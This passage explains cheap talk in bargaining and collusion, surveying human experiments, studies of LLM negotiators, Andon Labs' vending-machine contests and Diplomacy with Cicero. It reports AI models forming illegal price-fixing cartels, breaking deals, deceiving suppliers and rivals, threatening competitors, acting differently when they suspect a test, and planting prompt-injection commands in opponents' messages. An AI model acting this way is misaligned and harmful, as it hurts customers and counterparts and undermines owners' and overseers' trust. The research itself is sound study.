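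A buyer with a value of 0.50 gains nothing from buying at a price of 0.50 or 0.60, so it does better by truthfully saying it isn't keen. A buyer with a value of 0.70 does equally well either way, so only buyers with values above 0.70 say they are keen. Sellers face the same choice in reverse.

The average gain is 0.135, compared with 0.125 if the two had always used a price of 0.50 and said nothing. Talk therefore helped, but the gain is below the limit of 9/64, or about 0.141.

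### People who talked and beat the limit

Kathleen Valley, Leigh Thompson, Robert Gibbons and Max Bazerman had people play a double auction in *How Communication Improves Efficiency in Bargaining Games* (2002). Only some pairs could communicate before they bid. Those who communicated captured more of the available gain than the theoretical limit.

This doesn't contradict the theorem, which assumes that people mislead each other whenever they gain from it, because many people in the experiment were honest about what the item was worth to them. Pairs also used the conversation to agree on one price, which both then submitted. In the earlier example, a buyer with a value of 0.75 and a seller with a cost of 0.60 could agree on 0.675 and trade. If they had chosen their bids separately, the buyer would have bid less than the seller asked, and they wouldn't have traded.

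Agreeing on a single price helps even if neither side is fully honest, because it removes the gap that cautious bidding leaves between the bid and the ask. But some honesty is necessary. If the pair split the difference between their stated limits, a seller with a cost of 0.20 who claimed 0.60 would raise the price from 0.475 to 0.675. If everyone exaggerated like this, many pairs would wrongly conclude that no deal was possible.

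### Haggling with and without words

*How Well Can LLMs Negotiate?* (2024) introduced NegotiationArena, an open-source set of bargaining games for language models that later researchers have reused with newer models. In most such games, agents send both words and offers. An offer isn't cheap talk if the other side can accept it and hold the sender to it. To measure the effect of the words, an experimenter has to remove them and keep the offers.

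In *LLM Rationalis?*, Shah, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) had AI models haggle over the price of a house. The asking price was $240,000, the buyer would pay up to $235,000, and the seller would accept $225,000 or more. Four small OpenAI models each played both sides of 100 negotiations, and the researchers compared the models with people from an earlier experiment.

| | Median price, free text | Median price, numbers only |
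|---|---|---|
| People | $230,000 | $230,000 |
| GPT-4.1 nano | $228,500 | $228,000 |
| o4-mini | $226,300 | $226,000 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | $225,000 | $225,000 |
| GPT-4o mini | $225,000 | $225,000 |

Messages changed the median price by at most $500. People split the gain evenly in both formats, while two of the models typically left the seller with none of it. Some sellers disclosed their limit early, against their instructions. However, these results come from one house with one pair of limits. The models may be weak sellers, or they may just favour $225,000, a round number somewhat below the asking price.

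*When LLM Agents Negotiate* (Liang and Xu, 2026) reports a larger comparison with nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba. A seller and a buyer took turns proposing an order quantity and a total payment, for up to ten rounds. Only the buyer knew whether demand for the product was high or low. The comparison covered 2,160 negotiations with free text and another 2,160 with numbers only.

Letting the buyer and seller talk raised the agreement rate from 96.4% to 98.9%, and the share of the possible profit they captured from 92.8% to 95.4%. The seller's cost was public in this game, and a rational pair would capture essentially all of the profit. Even when they could talk, the models did slightly worse than that.

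Words also changed how some models divided the profit. When GPT-5-mini played both sides, the buyer's share was 51% with numbers only and 42% with words. In two of Google's Gemini models, the buyer got a larger share with words, and five of the nine models showed no detectable change. Because either both agents could write or neither could, we can't tell whether the seller's words persuaded the buyer or the buyer's words revealed something to the seller.

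In both studies, agents that couldn't write could still make and refuse several offers. A buyer who turns down $230,000 and proposes $226,000 has already revealed something about its limit. This may explain why letting agents write made so little difference.

### The first number and the last

Opening offers are strongly associated with final prices. Ríos, Manrique and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Rationality*, had Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each play 100 NegotiationArena games against itself. The seller's cost was between 20 and 40, the buyer's value was between 60 and 80, and the seller spoke first. The researchers scaled each price so that 0 was the seller's cost and 1 was the buyer's value. The rank correlation between opening and final prices on this scale was 0.78 for Claude and 0.91 for Gemini.

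Ríos and colleagues interpret this as anchoring, a bias in which the first number someone hears pulls their later judgements towards it. But the correlation could be high without any anchoring. The sellers often opened at 50, whatever their cost. If the final price were also close to 50 in every game, the two positions would rise and fall together as the limits changed, even if the opening had no effect on the final price. For example, a price of 50 is at 0.75 with limits of 20 and 60, but at 0.25 with limits of 40 and 80.

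The final prices were also close to the opening ones, so the buyers won few concessions. That fits both anchoring and a shared preference for round numbers. An experimenter could separate the two by choosing the opening offer at random. Ríos and colleagues ran no control without messages, so their results don't show whether the sellers' arguments helped hold the price.

In *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information*, Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues (2026) recorded offers separately from messages in a tournament of 15,000 negotiations. Five models haggled over 600 items, and in a third of cases no price could suit both sides. As a seller, OpenAI's o3 opened at about three times its minimum price, while the other models opened at about twice theirs. It then lowered its price faster than they did. When a deal was possible, o3 made a sale 96% of the time and took 77%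 of the joint gain on average.

o3 therefore lost few deals by opening aggressively. But the prompt had advised all the models to open aggressively, so the tournament partly measures how well they followed that advice. Every negotiation also allowed messages, so the separate records of words and offers don't show what would have happened without messages.

These deal rates can't be compared directly with the 56% of worthwhile deals that go through in Chatterjee and Samuelson's example, because the ranges of values make this an easier problem. For items from the Craigslist website, sellers' limits were between 0.6 and 0.9 times a low reference price, and buyers' limits were between 0.4 and 2.1 times that price. A fixed price of 0.9 times the reference would suit every seller and capture about 98% of the possible gain without any haggling, so the models had almost no room to beat the theoretical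 limit.

### Misleading messages that didn't pay

In *Used Car Salesbots?*, Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen (2026) tested whether agents can profit from knowing more than the other side. Pairs of agents haggled over ten cheap groceries in a double auction of up to six rounds, sending a message with each offer. Sometimes both agents knew each other's price limits, and sometimes one knew both limits while the other knew only the range its opponent's limit came from.

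| Model playing both sides | Buyer's share, both informed | Buyer's share, only the seller informed | Seller's share, only the buyer informed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 52% | 70% | 68% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 56% | 69% | 64% |
| GPT-5.2 | 53% | 66% | 62% |
| GPT-5.5 | 50% | 59% | 67% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 56% | 58% | 64% |

In every model, the agent that knew less got more of the gain. Standard theory predicts the opposite, but the researchers acknowledge that it assumes somewhat different bargaining rules.

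They attribute the result mainly to the offers. Agents that did not know the other side's limit opened with a price beyond it in about two-thirds of trials, compared with 5–7% of trials when both knew everything. Informed agents made less aggressive opening offers and conceded more. Not knowing the limit worked like a commitment to a tough position, because an agent can't moderate its demands to suit a limit it doesn't know.

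The informed agents did try to mislead. GPT-5.2, as a judge, rated their honesty at 1.0 to 1.3 on a scale from 0 to 4, where 0 is an outright lie and 1 is a misleading statement that is technically true. In one game, a seller played by Claude Opus 4.7 claimed its lowest price was about $1 higher than it really was. A second judge largely agreed on which agents were more honest, but classed more statements as lies.

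Miceli-Barone and colleagues then removed the messages from games between two copies of GPT-5.2. This cut the uninformed buyer's advantage roughly in half but did not significantly change the uninformed seller's. The uninformed buyer was therefore better off with messages, even though the seller's were often misleading. By this measure, the exchange as a whole was not manipulative for the buyer. The seller's messages may still have hurt the buyer, if the buyer's own messages helped more than the seller's hurt.

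Training can make misleading messages more effective. The researchers trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, with a reward based only on its profit. A model trained as the buyer got much lower prices and became less honest. Without messages, its price advantage almost disappeared, so it had been getting those prices through its messages. A model trained as the seller kept its high prices without messages, but in one condition its deal rate fell from 63% to 2.5%. Its messages had apparently led buyers to accept offers they would otherwise have refused.

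Some bluffs concern a rival offer instead of the speaker's own limit. In the house sale, Shah and colleagues found that o4-mini invented an outside alternative in 7% of its free-text negotiations and GPT-4.1 nano in 5%, compared with 3% for people. These bluffs don't seem to have mattered much, since the models reached almost the same typical price when they couldn't write messages. Agents have also lied to suppliers in a simulated vending business.

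### Warm words and planted commands

The people who write an agent's prompt can also influence how it talks. *Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition in which 253 people from more than 50 countries wrote prompts for negotiating agents. Every agent ran on GPT-4o-mini and faced all the others, for about 120,000 negotiations. The agents haggled over a chair. They also negotiated a lease and a job offer, where both sides could gain by trading concessions on different issues.

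Another model scored how much each prompt emphasised warmth (friendliness and sympathy) and dominance (assertiveness and self-interest). Agents with warmer prompts reached more deals but claimed less for themselves in those deals, while dominant agents claimed more. In the lease and job negotiations, warm agents still earned more overall because they reached agreement more often.

The competition had no condition without messages, so we can't tell from it whether the friendly language caused the extra deals. An agent prompted to be sympathetic probably also makes more generous offers. An experimenter could separate the two effects by fixing the sequence of offers and changing only the tone of the messages.

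The agent that claimed the most value used prompt injection. It was instructed to plant commands in its messages that made opponents reveal their bargaining positions. Whenever an opponent then offered worse terms than it had revealed, the agent asked, "how am I supposed to do that?"

Cheap-talk theory doesn't cover this attack, which works because the receiver mistakes a planted command for an instruction from its own side. So the receiver could lose by reading the message even if it had no reason to believe any of it.

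### When words are the only way to make a proposal

Words matter far more when agents have no other way to make proposals. Yao, Zou and Hawkins (2026), in *Talk is Cheap, Communication is Hard*, gave pairs of agents a shared supply of materials such as wood and stone. Each agent had private projects that needed particular combinations of materials. Each could send up to five messages before both submitted their orders at the same time. If their combined orders exceeded the supply of any material, both earned nothing that round.

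The researchers used Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 mini and Qwen 3.5 Flash, and varied how much the agents' goals conflicted. In the games with the strongest conflict, the best joint result was worth half of what the agents could have earned if each had the whole supply to itself. The table shows how much of the best joint result each model achieved when it played a copy of itself.

| Conflict between the agents' goals | Without messages | With messages |
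|---|---|---|
| Strong | 18% | 63% |
| Moderate | 29% | 75% |
| None | 57% | 87% |

These effects are much larger than the 2.6 points that words added in Liang and Xu's negotiations. Yao and colleagues' silent agents could not make offers either, so each had to guess what the other would order. Even agents with compatible goals often guessed wrong, because several plans could work and both agents had to choose matching ones.

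The silent pairs in Valley and colleagues' experiment were in a similar position, because each person submitted one price without hearing from the other. This makes it misleading to compare people with price-haggling models. Talk may have helped people so much partly because it was their only chance to propose prices to each other.

The models didn't always do what they had agreed to after talking. Orders exceeded the supply in about 16% of rounds in the main experiment, and a judge model found that an agent had abandoned an agreement in 42% of those rounds. Some agents worked out a new order without referring to a split they had proposed. Others dropped the agreed plan when they noticed one that would earn them more.

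Breaking the agreement often made no sense even for a selfish agent. If a plan uses up a material, an agent that orders more than its share pushes the total over the limit and earns nothing. A promise to stick to such a plan is therefore self-committing, unlike a promise to order the cheap meal at a shared dinner. This makes the problem look more like a failure to keep track of the plan than a deliberate betrayal, although Yao and colleagues leave fully separating the two explanations to future work.

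In games between GPT-5 mini and Qwen 3.5 Flash, giving both agents full details of each other's projects raised total earnings from 80% to 85% of the best joint result, but barely changed the share of rounds with an abandoned agreement, which went from 14.8% to 13.8%.

### Agents that agree to lose money

In a test that Liang and Xu describe, Anthropic let its employees' Claude agents trade real belongings in a marketplace called Project Deal. More capable agents sold for higher prices and bought for lower ones, so using a weaker model can cost its owner money. The result doesn't show whether the more capable agents got better prices because of their messages or their offers.

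A weak agent can also leave its owner with a deal that is worse than no deal. In *The Automated but Risky Game* (2025), Shenzhe Zhu and colleagues studied agents that bought and sold for consumers. According to Ríos and colleagues, some of these agents exceeded their users' budgets, and others failed to agree although a suitable price existed. In Liang and Xu's main experiment, the weakest model from each company accepted contracts that lost money for one side in 19% of negotiations, while the strongest models never did.

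A skilled opponent makes such mistakes more likely. When no price could suit both sides in Bergemann and colleagues' tournament, GPT-4.1 still sold to o3 at a loss in 11.5% of negotiations, and Gemini 2.5 Flash did so in 9.5%. When o3 played both sides, it never sold at a loss. The prompt told every agent to check its profit before acting. Because o3 could send messages as well as make offers, the tournament doesn't show which caused the weaker sellers' losses.

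Liang and Xu recommend an automatic profit check for weaker models. A simple program that refused any price beyond the owner's limit would have prevented these losses, whatever the other side wrote. The check would not have helped Gemini 2.5 Flash when it bought from o3 at prices within its limit and kept only 12% of the gain.

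## Rival sellers who can email one another

A buyer who dislikes one seller's price can usually try another. Sellers would all earn more if they agreed to stop undercutting each other, but in the United States the Sherman Act makes such agreements a crime. No court will enforce one, so their promises to each other are cheap talk. During 2026, the AI-testing company Andon Labs put successive language models in charge of competing vending machines and let them email one another, and many of the models tried to fix prices.

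### Why a one-day agreement fails

In a contest that Andon ran in July, three models paid $1.50 a bottle for the drinks they sold. GPT-5.6 Sol proposed that none of them sell for less than $2.15, promising that all three would sell out at a profit within days. The others agreed, and Sol then cut its own price to $2.14 (Reece 2026, citing TechCrunch).

Suppose customers buy 30 bottles a day from whichever machine is cheapest, and split evenly if machines tie for the lowest price. If all three sellers charge $2.15, each sells 10 bottles at a profit of 65 cents per bottle and earns $6.50. A seller who charges $2.14 while the others keep to $2.15 sells all 30 bottles at a profit of 64 cents per bottle and earns $19.20.

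Like the diners' promises, the promise to charge $2.15 is neither self-committing nor self-signalling. If a seller's rivals believe the promise, the seller gains $12.70 by breaking it. The same temptation exists at any lower price that leaves a reasonable profit, so if the sellers meet only once, theory predicts that they will ignore the agreement and charge little more than $1.50.

The assumption that the cheapest machine takes every customer is close to how the simulation works. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) notes that customers there almost always pick the cheapest option. Сизов's *Клод Опус 5 став "безжальним", керуючи торговельним автоматом* (2026), a Ukrainian account of the contest, reports that Claude Opus 5's water sales fell to zero overnight when Sol cut its price by a cent.

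### What tomorrow's profit is worth

Sellers who meet every day can punish a cheat. Suppose they agree that if anyone undercuts, they will all sell at cost from then on. Let d be how much a seller values a dollar of the next period's profit compared with a dollar today. It may be below 1 because the seller is impatient, or because the game might end first. A seller who keeps the agreement expects

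6.50 × (1 + d + d² + …) = 6.50/(1 − d),

while one who undercuts earns 19.20 once and nothing afterwards. Keeping the agreement pays if

d ≥ 1 − 6.50/19.20 ≈ 0.66.

A given profit next period must therefore be worth at least 66% of the same profit today. The number of bottles doesn't affect this threshold, because it multiplies both sides equally.

A period here means the time rivals need to notice a price cut and respond. If they check each other's machines only once a week, a seller who undercuts the others keeps the whole market for a week, and the agreement holds only if next week's profit counts for at least 66% as much as this week's. Secrecy makes agreements harder to sustain because it lengthens the period.

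Cheating is also more tempting when there are more sellers, because each gets a smaller share of the agreed profit but one who cheats still takes the whole market. With the same prices, the threshold is 49% for two sellers, 75% for four and 87% for eight.

The punishment matters just as much. If the other two sellers merely match the cheat's $2.14, everyone earns $6.40 a day, only 10 cents less than under the agreement. A seller who expected nothing worse would undercut unless it valued the next period's profit at more than 99% of today's. In July, Opus 5 responded to Sol by matching its price. In this example, that response would stop Sol's gains but do almost nothing to deter it from cheating.

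A known final day causes a further problem. A seller who values all days equally and trusts the others to keep the agreement to the end would cheat only in the last two days, since three more days at $6.50 are worth $19.50. But if everyone plans to cheat then, each seller has a reason to start earlier, and the same reasoning repeats back to the first day, as it would among the diners. The vending contests last exactly one simulated year, so in strict theory the sellers have little reason to keep their word even in January. People rarely reason that far back, and a model may not either.

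### What talk adds to silence

Repetition makes high prices possible but not certain. The sellers could sustain a floor of $1.80 or $3.00 with about the same patience as one of $2.15, provided customers would pay it. Selling close to cost every day is also an equilibrium.

In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024), Sara Fish, Yannai Gonczarowski and Ran Shorrer found that language models setting prices in simulated markets quickly reached prices above the competitive level, even though they couldn't message each other. So a high price in a market where sellers can email one another doesn't prove that the emails caused it.

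But coordinating without messages is awkward because the first seller to raise its price loses customers until the others follow, and they may not understand why it raised its price. With messages, sellers can arrange to raise prices on the same day. They can also say in advance how they will respond if one of them cheats, which they otherwise couldn't learn from prices until someone had cheated.

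In *Explicit vs. Tacit Collusion* (2012), Miguel Fonseca and Hans-Theo Normann had people set prices in markets of two, four, six or eight sellers, with or without a chance to communicate. Communication raised profits in markets of every size, and most in the medium-sized ones. This is probably because two sellers can often keep prices high without talking, while sellers in a large group are tempted to undercut one another even after an explicit agreement. Participants used messages to settle disputes as well as to choose prices. Groups that had talked kept colluding after the experimenters switched communication off, so banning messages may not undo an agreement that sellers have already reached.

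*Communication, Renegotiation, and the Scope for Collusion* (David Cooper and Kai-Uwe Kühn, 2014) examines which messages help sellers collude. Its game has only two periods, so any punishment for undercutting in the first must come in the second. Suppose we add a second day to the vending example, with two equilibria, one paying each seller $20 and the other paying each $5. A seller who undercuts on the first day gains $12.70 but loses $15 if its rivals respond with the $5 equilibrium. The threat is credible because once everyone expects that equilibrium, no seller gains by departing from it alone.

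Cooper and Kühn found that credible threats to punish cheating improved collusion more than any other kind of message, though promises to collude also helped. Players made credible threats only when they could write freely, and not when they were limited to a set of messages that included threats of punishment.

Some players could also talk again between the two periods. In theory this should weaken collusion. Even after one seller cheats, every seller prefers the $20 equilibrium to the $5 one, so the cheat can propose that they play the $20 one anyway. Sellers who expect the others to agree have less to fear from cheating. In the experiment, the chance to renegotiate made collusion more successful, so people's threats and reproaches evidently matter in ways this theory leaves out.

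### Cartels at the vending machines

In Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, a single model starts with $500 and runs a vending machine for a simulated year. It finds suppliers, negotiates by email, sets prices and answers complaints, and its score is its final bank balance. In the competitive version, Vending-Bench Arena, several models run machines at the same location. They can email and trade with one another, but each has its own score.

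Claude Opus 4.6 organised a cartel in the Arena in February. It recruited all three competitors, including Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, and set prices of $2.50 for standard items and $3.00 for water, according to a summary by the website Claude World. GPT-5.5, which later made more money in the Arena than Opus 4.7, quoted prices honestly to suppliers and refunded every customer who asked, but it also took part in price cartels.

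Opus 4.8, which Andon tested in May, fixed prices less often than earlier Claude models. But in one case it accepted a price-fixing proposal, raised its main drink prices by about 34%, and later noted that "the collusion held perfectly". It also made the kind of threats that had worked for Cooper and Kühn's participants. When another seller charged less than the agreed price, Opus 4.8 told it that a price war would hurt everyone but "Eastport would bleed out first", because Opus 4.8 and its partner had larger reserves.

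A seller's reserves affect whether such a threat is believable. In the simple model, a price war costs every seller the same future profit, and each can keep selling at cost forever. In the simulation, each machine also costs $2 a day to operate, and a seller that fails to pay for more than ten days in a row is out of the game. A well-funded seller can therefore threaten to outlast a poor one, and it has a reason to carry out the threat because it would then have fewer competitors.

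In June, Andon Labs ran five Arena games between Claude Fable 5, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that only Fable 5 proposed a cartel. Opus 4.8 accepted invitations, and GPT-5.5, despite its earlier cartels, always refused. Fable 5 still finished last. In its reasoning during a single run, Fable 5 first ruled out price-fixing as "unethical and illegal, even in a simulation", but later considered presenting a price agreement as market stabilisation.

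Five games are a small sample, so Andon also ran 24 trials in other business simulations. Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of its 12 trials and Opus 4.8 in 4 of its 12. If both models were equally prone to collude, a gap at least this large would still occur about one time in ten. Fable 5 sent around six times as many emails to other agents, which gave it more opportunities to collude, but a larger share of its emails also concerned coordination.

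Researchers at Harvard Business School, working with Andon, saw similar behaviour in markets with four sellers. In one market, described in Harvard Gazette's *Single-minded pursuit of profit can get firms in trouble*, three agents formed an alliance named the Bay Street Triumvirate. It broke up when one member found another charging less than the agreed price and called this a "declaration of war". The fourth seller was outside the alliance, so it could also undercut that price without breaking any promise.

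### Fourteen broken agreements

In the July contest, Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 played six games against one another. The agents knew their rivals were AI models but saw only human names, so they could not tell which model they were dealing with. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) reports that Opus 5 broke 11 agreements across the six games, GPT-5.6 Sol two and Kimi K3 one.

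These counts don't give a promise-breaking rate, because a model that makes more agreements has more to break. Opus 5 proposed or joined cartels in all six games. To compare the models' reliability, we would need to know how many agreements each one kept, and for how long.

After Sol cut its price to $2.14, Opus 5 accused it of manipulation but decided not to report it to the management address that Andon had given the agents. When Opus 5 then matched the price, Sol complained to management and asked for a penalty. An automatic reply said that management might or might not act on the report. It never did, so the agents could report each other but had no enforcement.

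Opus 5 next suggested that each seller stock different products. Сизов describes this as a way for sellers to avoid trusting one another on price. Such an arrangement could be easier to sustain than a price floor, because a seller can change a price at once but has to order a rival's product and wait for delivery before selling it. Sol proposed minimum prices instead. Opus 5 refused because this would violate the Sherman Act, but later wrote to Sol that it had reconsidered and would accept a fixed price.

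Opus 5's private reasoning shows that this offer was a trick, since it planned to propose cooperation while cutting prices on its most profitable items. Sol turned the offer down and reported it, so the message misled nobody. When Sol made its own proposal in July, however, the other sellers believed it and lost sales. Whether that proposal was manipulative by the definition used for receivers depends on what they would have earned by ignoring it. If the alternative was a price war with almost no profit, a day without sales cost them little. This may be one reason sellers accept such offers from rivals they have no grounds to trust.

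Kimi K3 did worse from a later deal. It agreed on prices with Opus 5, but Sol, which had declined to join, undercut them both. Opus 5 immediately lowered its prices but waited a week to tell Kimi. An agreement between two sellers doesn't protect them once an outsider is cheaper, so Opus 5 had good reason to abandon it. But its silence hurt Kimi, which had no warning that the agreement was over.

Opus 5 also started buying in bulk and offered its rivals large wholesale discounts if they charged the retail prices it wanted. Unlike a promise, such a discount changes the rival's payoff, so it can make a price agreement worth keeping. Sol kept reporting these offers to management.

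Despite all this activity, Opus 5 finished second with about $7,000, behind GPT-5.6 Sol with about $7,400 and ahead of Kimi K3 with about $3,200, according to TechFeed. Several news reports, including those by TechRepublic and Сизов and Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026), credit Opus 5 with $11,182 in the competition, but that figure is its average from the single-player test, where it had no rivals to collude with or betray.

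### September without cartels

In September, Andon ran four Arena games between newer models from three companies. According to Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026), none of the models colluded. GPT-6 Sol won three of the games.

Four games without a cartel are weak evidence on their own. If these models colluded in a quarter of their games, they would still play four in a row without colluding almost a third of the time. A cartel also needs at least two willing sellers, so one model's refusal can prevent another from colluding. Opus 5.5's reasoning is better evidence. The model considered collusion about thirty times and rejected it every time, whereas Opus 5 had pursued cartels in every game.

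The improvement did not extend to honesty in general. All three September models deceived suppliers, and Grok 4.7 also lied to its rivals. Refusing to fix prices and telling the truth are separate habits, so a receiver can't infer one from the other.

The two contests also allow a rough check on whether the July cartels raised profits. The table, which leaves out Kimi K3, compares what each model earned in competition with what it earned alone.

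| Model | Alone | In the Arena | Arena as a share of solo balance |
|---|---|---|---|
| **July, with cartels** | | | |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | $9,619 | about $7,400 | 77% |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | about $7,000 | 63% |
| **September, no cartels** | | | |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | $10,530 | 73% |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | $7,930 | 75% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | $8,094 | 88% |

The July sellers kept no larger a share of their solo earnings than the September sellers did, and Opus 5 kept the smallest share of all. We would expect the July sellers to have kept more if cartels had shielded them from competition. The result fits with agreements that collapsed too quickly to raise profits, but it is only suggestive, because the groups faced different rivals and a seller's final balance also depends on what it pays its suppliers. Nobody has run the same models in the Arena with email switched off, which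 would show how the messages affected prices and profits.

### Traders with a chat channel

Models have also tried to fix prices in a market that Andon did not design. *An inquiry into emergent collusion in Large Language Models* describes a simulated auction with three buyers and three sellers, all language models. In each of eight rounds, every seller submitted an asking price and every buyer a bid, without seeing the others' current prices. The auction matched asks with bids, and each matched pair traded at the midpoint of its ask and bid. The agents could send messages, but the prompt suggested no use for them and explicitly allowed silence.

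All 13 models tested, most of them from 2025, used the channel to coordinate prices in at least some games. Sellers proposed price floors and urged each other not to undercut. Some drew up rotations, in which sellers would take turns asking slightly less than the others to get that round's trade. A rotation can make an agreement easier to keep, because a seller who sits out one round expects to get the trade in a later one. With only eight rounds, however, the last seller in the rotation has to trust the others to let it take its turn when they no longer need its cooperation.

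Another model, OpenAI's o3, read the records and scored each agent's conduct from 0 to 10 for illegality. The share of games with a score of at least 7 was highest for Grok 4 (75%) and DeepSeek R1 (71%) and lowest for GPT-4o (23%) and Grok 3 Beta (19%). o3 was also one of the tested models, and its share was 51%.

These scores are better evidence of what the agents tried to do than of what they achieved, because they rate messages and conduct, and a seller can propose a price floor of 70 that everyone ignores. Claude Sonnet 4 claimed in one message that the sellers had pushed clearing prices from 66 to 83, but a seller's own message is much weaker evidence than a comparison of prices with and without the channel.

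The scores also mix agreements within one side of the market with agreements between a buyer and a seller. When the researcher stopped sellers from messaging other sellers, and buyers from messaging other buyers, some agents made deals with the other side. Claude Opus 4 told a buyer, "I'll ask 40, you bid 64, clearing at 52." The low ask and high bid helped the pair get matched, and the midpoint gave them the price they had agreed on. The judge gave this conduct a 9. But it is much like what the haggling pairs did when they agreed on a price before submitting their bids. It may also undercut a cartel, because if the other sellers have promised to ask at least 63, a seller who arranges to trade at 52 gives the buyer a better price.

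### Profit as the only instruction

In both simulations, the prompt gave agents a reason to collude and no rule against it. Andon's single-player prompt says that only the final bank balance counts. The auction prompt went further, telling each agent that it was purely an execution algorithm and that another system handled risk checks, which an agent could take to mean that legal problems were not its concern. The experiments show what models do when an owner asks for profit and says nothing about the law. The auction study leaves open whether an explicit instruction to obey antitrust law would stop the collusion. Such an instruction might help, since in a separate test of AI managers that TechRepublic mentions, a clear instruction not to coerce others reduced the worst behaviour in every model.

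The theoretical prediction also depends on the exact wording of the goal. TechRepublic describes the agents' mission in July as making more money than the other models, while Andon's rules score each agent on its own balance. A cartel that adds $1,000 to every balance helps an agent scored on its own balance, but not one whose only goal is to finish first. An agent with that goal has reason to propose a price floor and then undercut it, however long the game lasts, because its rivals' losses help it as much as its own gains.

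The models also knew or suspected that the market was not real. Opus 4.8 once went ahead with a price agreement after reasoning that the simulation allowed it, and another time declined to collude because it thought this was probably against the rules. A model that suspects it is in a simulation may collude more freely because no real customer pays the higher price, or behave better than usual because it expects someone to be checking. The first effect could help explain July's cartels, and the second could equally help explain September's clean games.

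Lukas Petersson, a co-founder of Andon, accepts that awareness may have influenced the models but doubts that it excuses them. He argues, as Сизов reports, that we tolerate people doing terrible things in video games because we trust them to know what is real, and that it is less clear whether AI models can tell. The question may be harder to settle with this test for newer models. 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026) reports that, in November, Claude Fable 5.2 recognised the single-player version and recalled details from the paper describing it. It suspected that a supplier's bankruptcy was a trap and that the businesses it traded with were fake. A seller that thinks its rivals are part of a test may try to give the correct answer to their emails, and its replies would then be weak evidence of how it would treat a competitor in a real market.

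## Alliances in Diplomacy and a game of conquest

When two vending-machine sellers agreed on prices, the third could undercut them both, but in a war the player left out of an agreement is often its target. Researchers study such agreements in board games where several players negotiate privately and make promises that no rule enforces.

### An alliance that needs its enemy

Suppose Red and Blue, who share an island with Green, must each attack either Green or the other. If both attack Green, each gains 2 and Green loses 4. If Red attacks Blue while Blue's army is away, Red takes 3 from Blue, but Green takes 2 of the land that Red left unguarded. If Red and Blue attack each other, neither makes progress and Green takes 2 from each. Red's payoff comes first:

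| | Blue attacks Green | Blue attacks Red |
|---|---|---|
| **Red attacks Green** | 2, 2 | −3, 1 |
| **Red attacks Blue** | 1, −3 | −2, −2 |

Red promises Blue that it will attack Green. If Blue believes this, Red earns 2 by keeping its word and 1 by breaking it, so the promise is self-committing. But as in Aumann's stag hunt, the promise isn't self-signalling, so Blue needs another reason to trust Red. Here Blue should join the attack if it thinks Red is more than 50% likely to keep its word.

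If the war has left Green too weak to hit back, Red gets 3 from attacking Blue when Blue attacks Green, and 0 when Blue attacks Red. Attacking Blue is now Red's better move in either case, so the game has become a prisoner's dilemma and the same promise is worthless. An ally who foresees this may stop attacking Green early, because Red has a reason to stay loyal only while Green is dangerous.

If Red, Blue and Green are equally placed, any two could ally against the third. *Cooperate to Compete* notes that cheap talk can help coalitions choose among such equilibria. If talk is private, Red can also promise Blue that it will attack Green while promising Green that it will attack Blue, which it couldn't do in public. If both believe Red, they attack each other, and Red can join whichever side it likes.

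An honest promise from Red gives Blue useful information, and Blue gains by acting on it. Green loses 4 without receiving any message, so a study that measured only the receiver's payoff would miss the harm to Green.

### Lies among human players

In Diplomacy, seven players control European powers just before the First World War and compete for spaces called supply centres. Whoever holds a majority of them wins. Each turn, the players talk privately in pairs and then submit their orders simultaneously. Equal forces block each other, so an attack often needs support from another unit, which may belong to another player.

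In *It Takes Two to Lie* (Peskov et al., 2020), people playing twelve games of Diplomacy labeled the messages they sent and received as truthful or not. *Should I Trust You?* (2025) reports that deceptive statements about moves made up less than 1.7% of all the messages. In a sample of 1,000 messages used to test a lie detector, 80 were lies of some kind. Lies can still matter at these rates, since players may exchange hundreds of messages in a game and one lie can be enough for a betrayal.

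*More Victories, Less Cooperation* (Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues, 2024) used similar labels in 24 games that mixed people with copies of an AI called Cicero. The people sent one another 2,276 messages and marked 45 of their own as lies. The recipients suspected 162 messages, but only five of those were lies. Flagging 162 messages at random would have caught about three. Since these players could barely detect lies, a receiver may do better to consider what the sender would gain by keeping its word.

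### How Cicero chose its words

Meta built Cicero in 2022, and it was the first AI to play the full game of Diplomacy at a human level. *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues, 2022) describes how it combined a language model with a planning program. The planner used the board and the conversations to predict what everyone would do, then chose Cicero's own move. It also picked a move for the player Cicero was talking to, the one that would help Cicero most among those the other player might plausibly make. The language model then wrote a message to fit both moves. Cicero revised its plan every time it sent or received a message and played the latest plan at the end of the turn.

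To train the language model, the researchers had to match each message in old human games with the moves it implied. Players sometimes lied or changed their minds, so their actual moves didn't always match their messages. The researchers therefore trained another model on conversations that appeared truthful and used it to infer the moves. Experts judged 93% of Cicero's draft messages consistent with its plan, compared with 76% for a language model that saw neither the plan nor the board.

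Cicero played 40 games in an anonymous online league and sent 5,277 messages. It scored more than twice the human average and finished in the top 10% of participants who had played more than one game.

The press and the developers disagreed about whether Cicero was honest. Popular Science ran the headline *Meta's new AI can use deceit to conquer a board game world*. Members of Meta's team, posting on Reddit as MetaAI_Official, replied that Cicero sometimes changed its mind but "does not intentionally lie". These descriptions are compatible, because Cicero wrote its messages to match its current plan, but a partner who relied on that plan could still suffer if Cicero dropped it without saying so. Honest messages could also reveal a coming attack, so the developers added filters to block messages that would harm Cicero strategically. Withholding such a message is not a lie, but it can leave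 a partner with a false belief.

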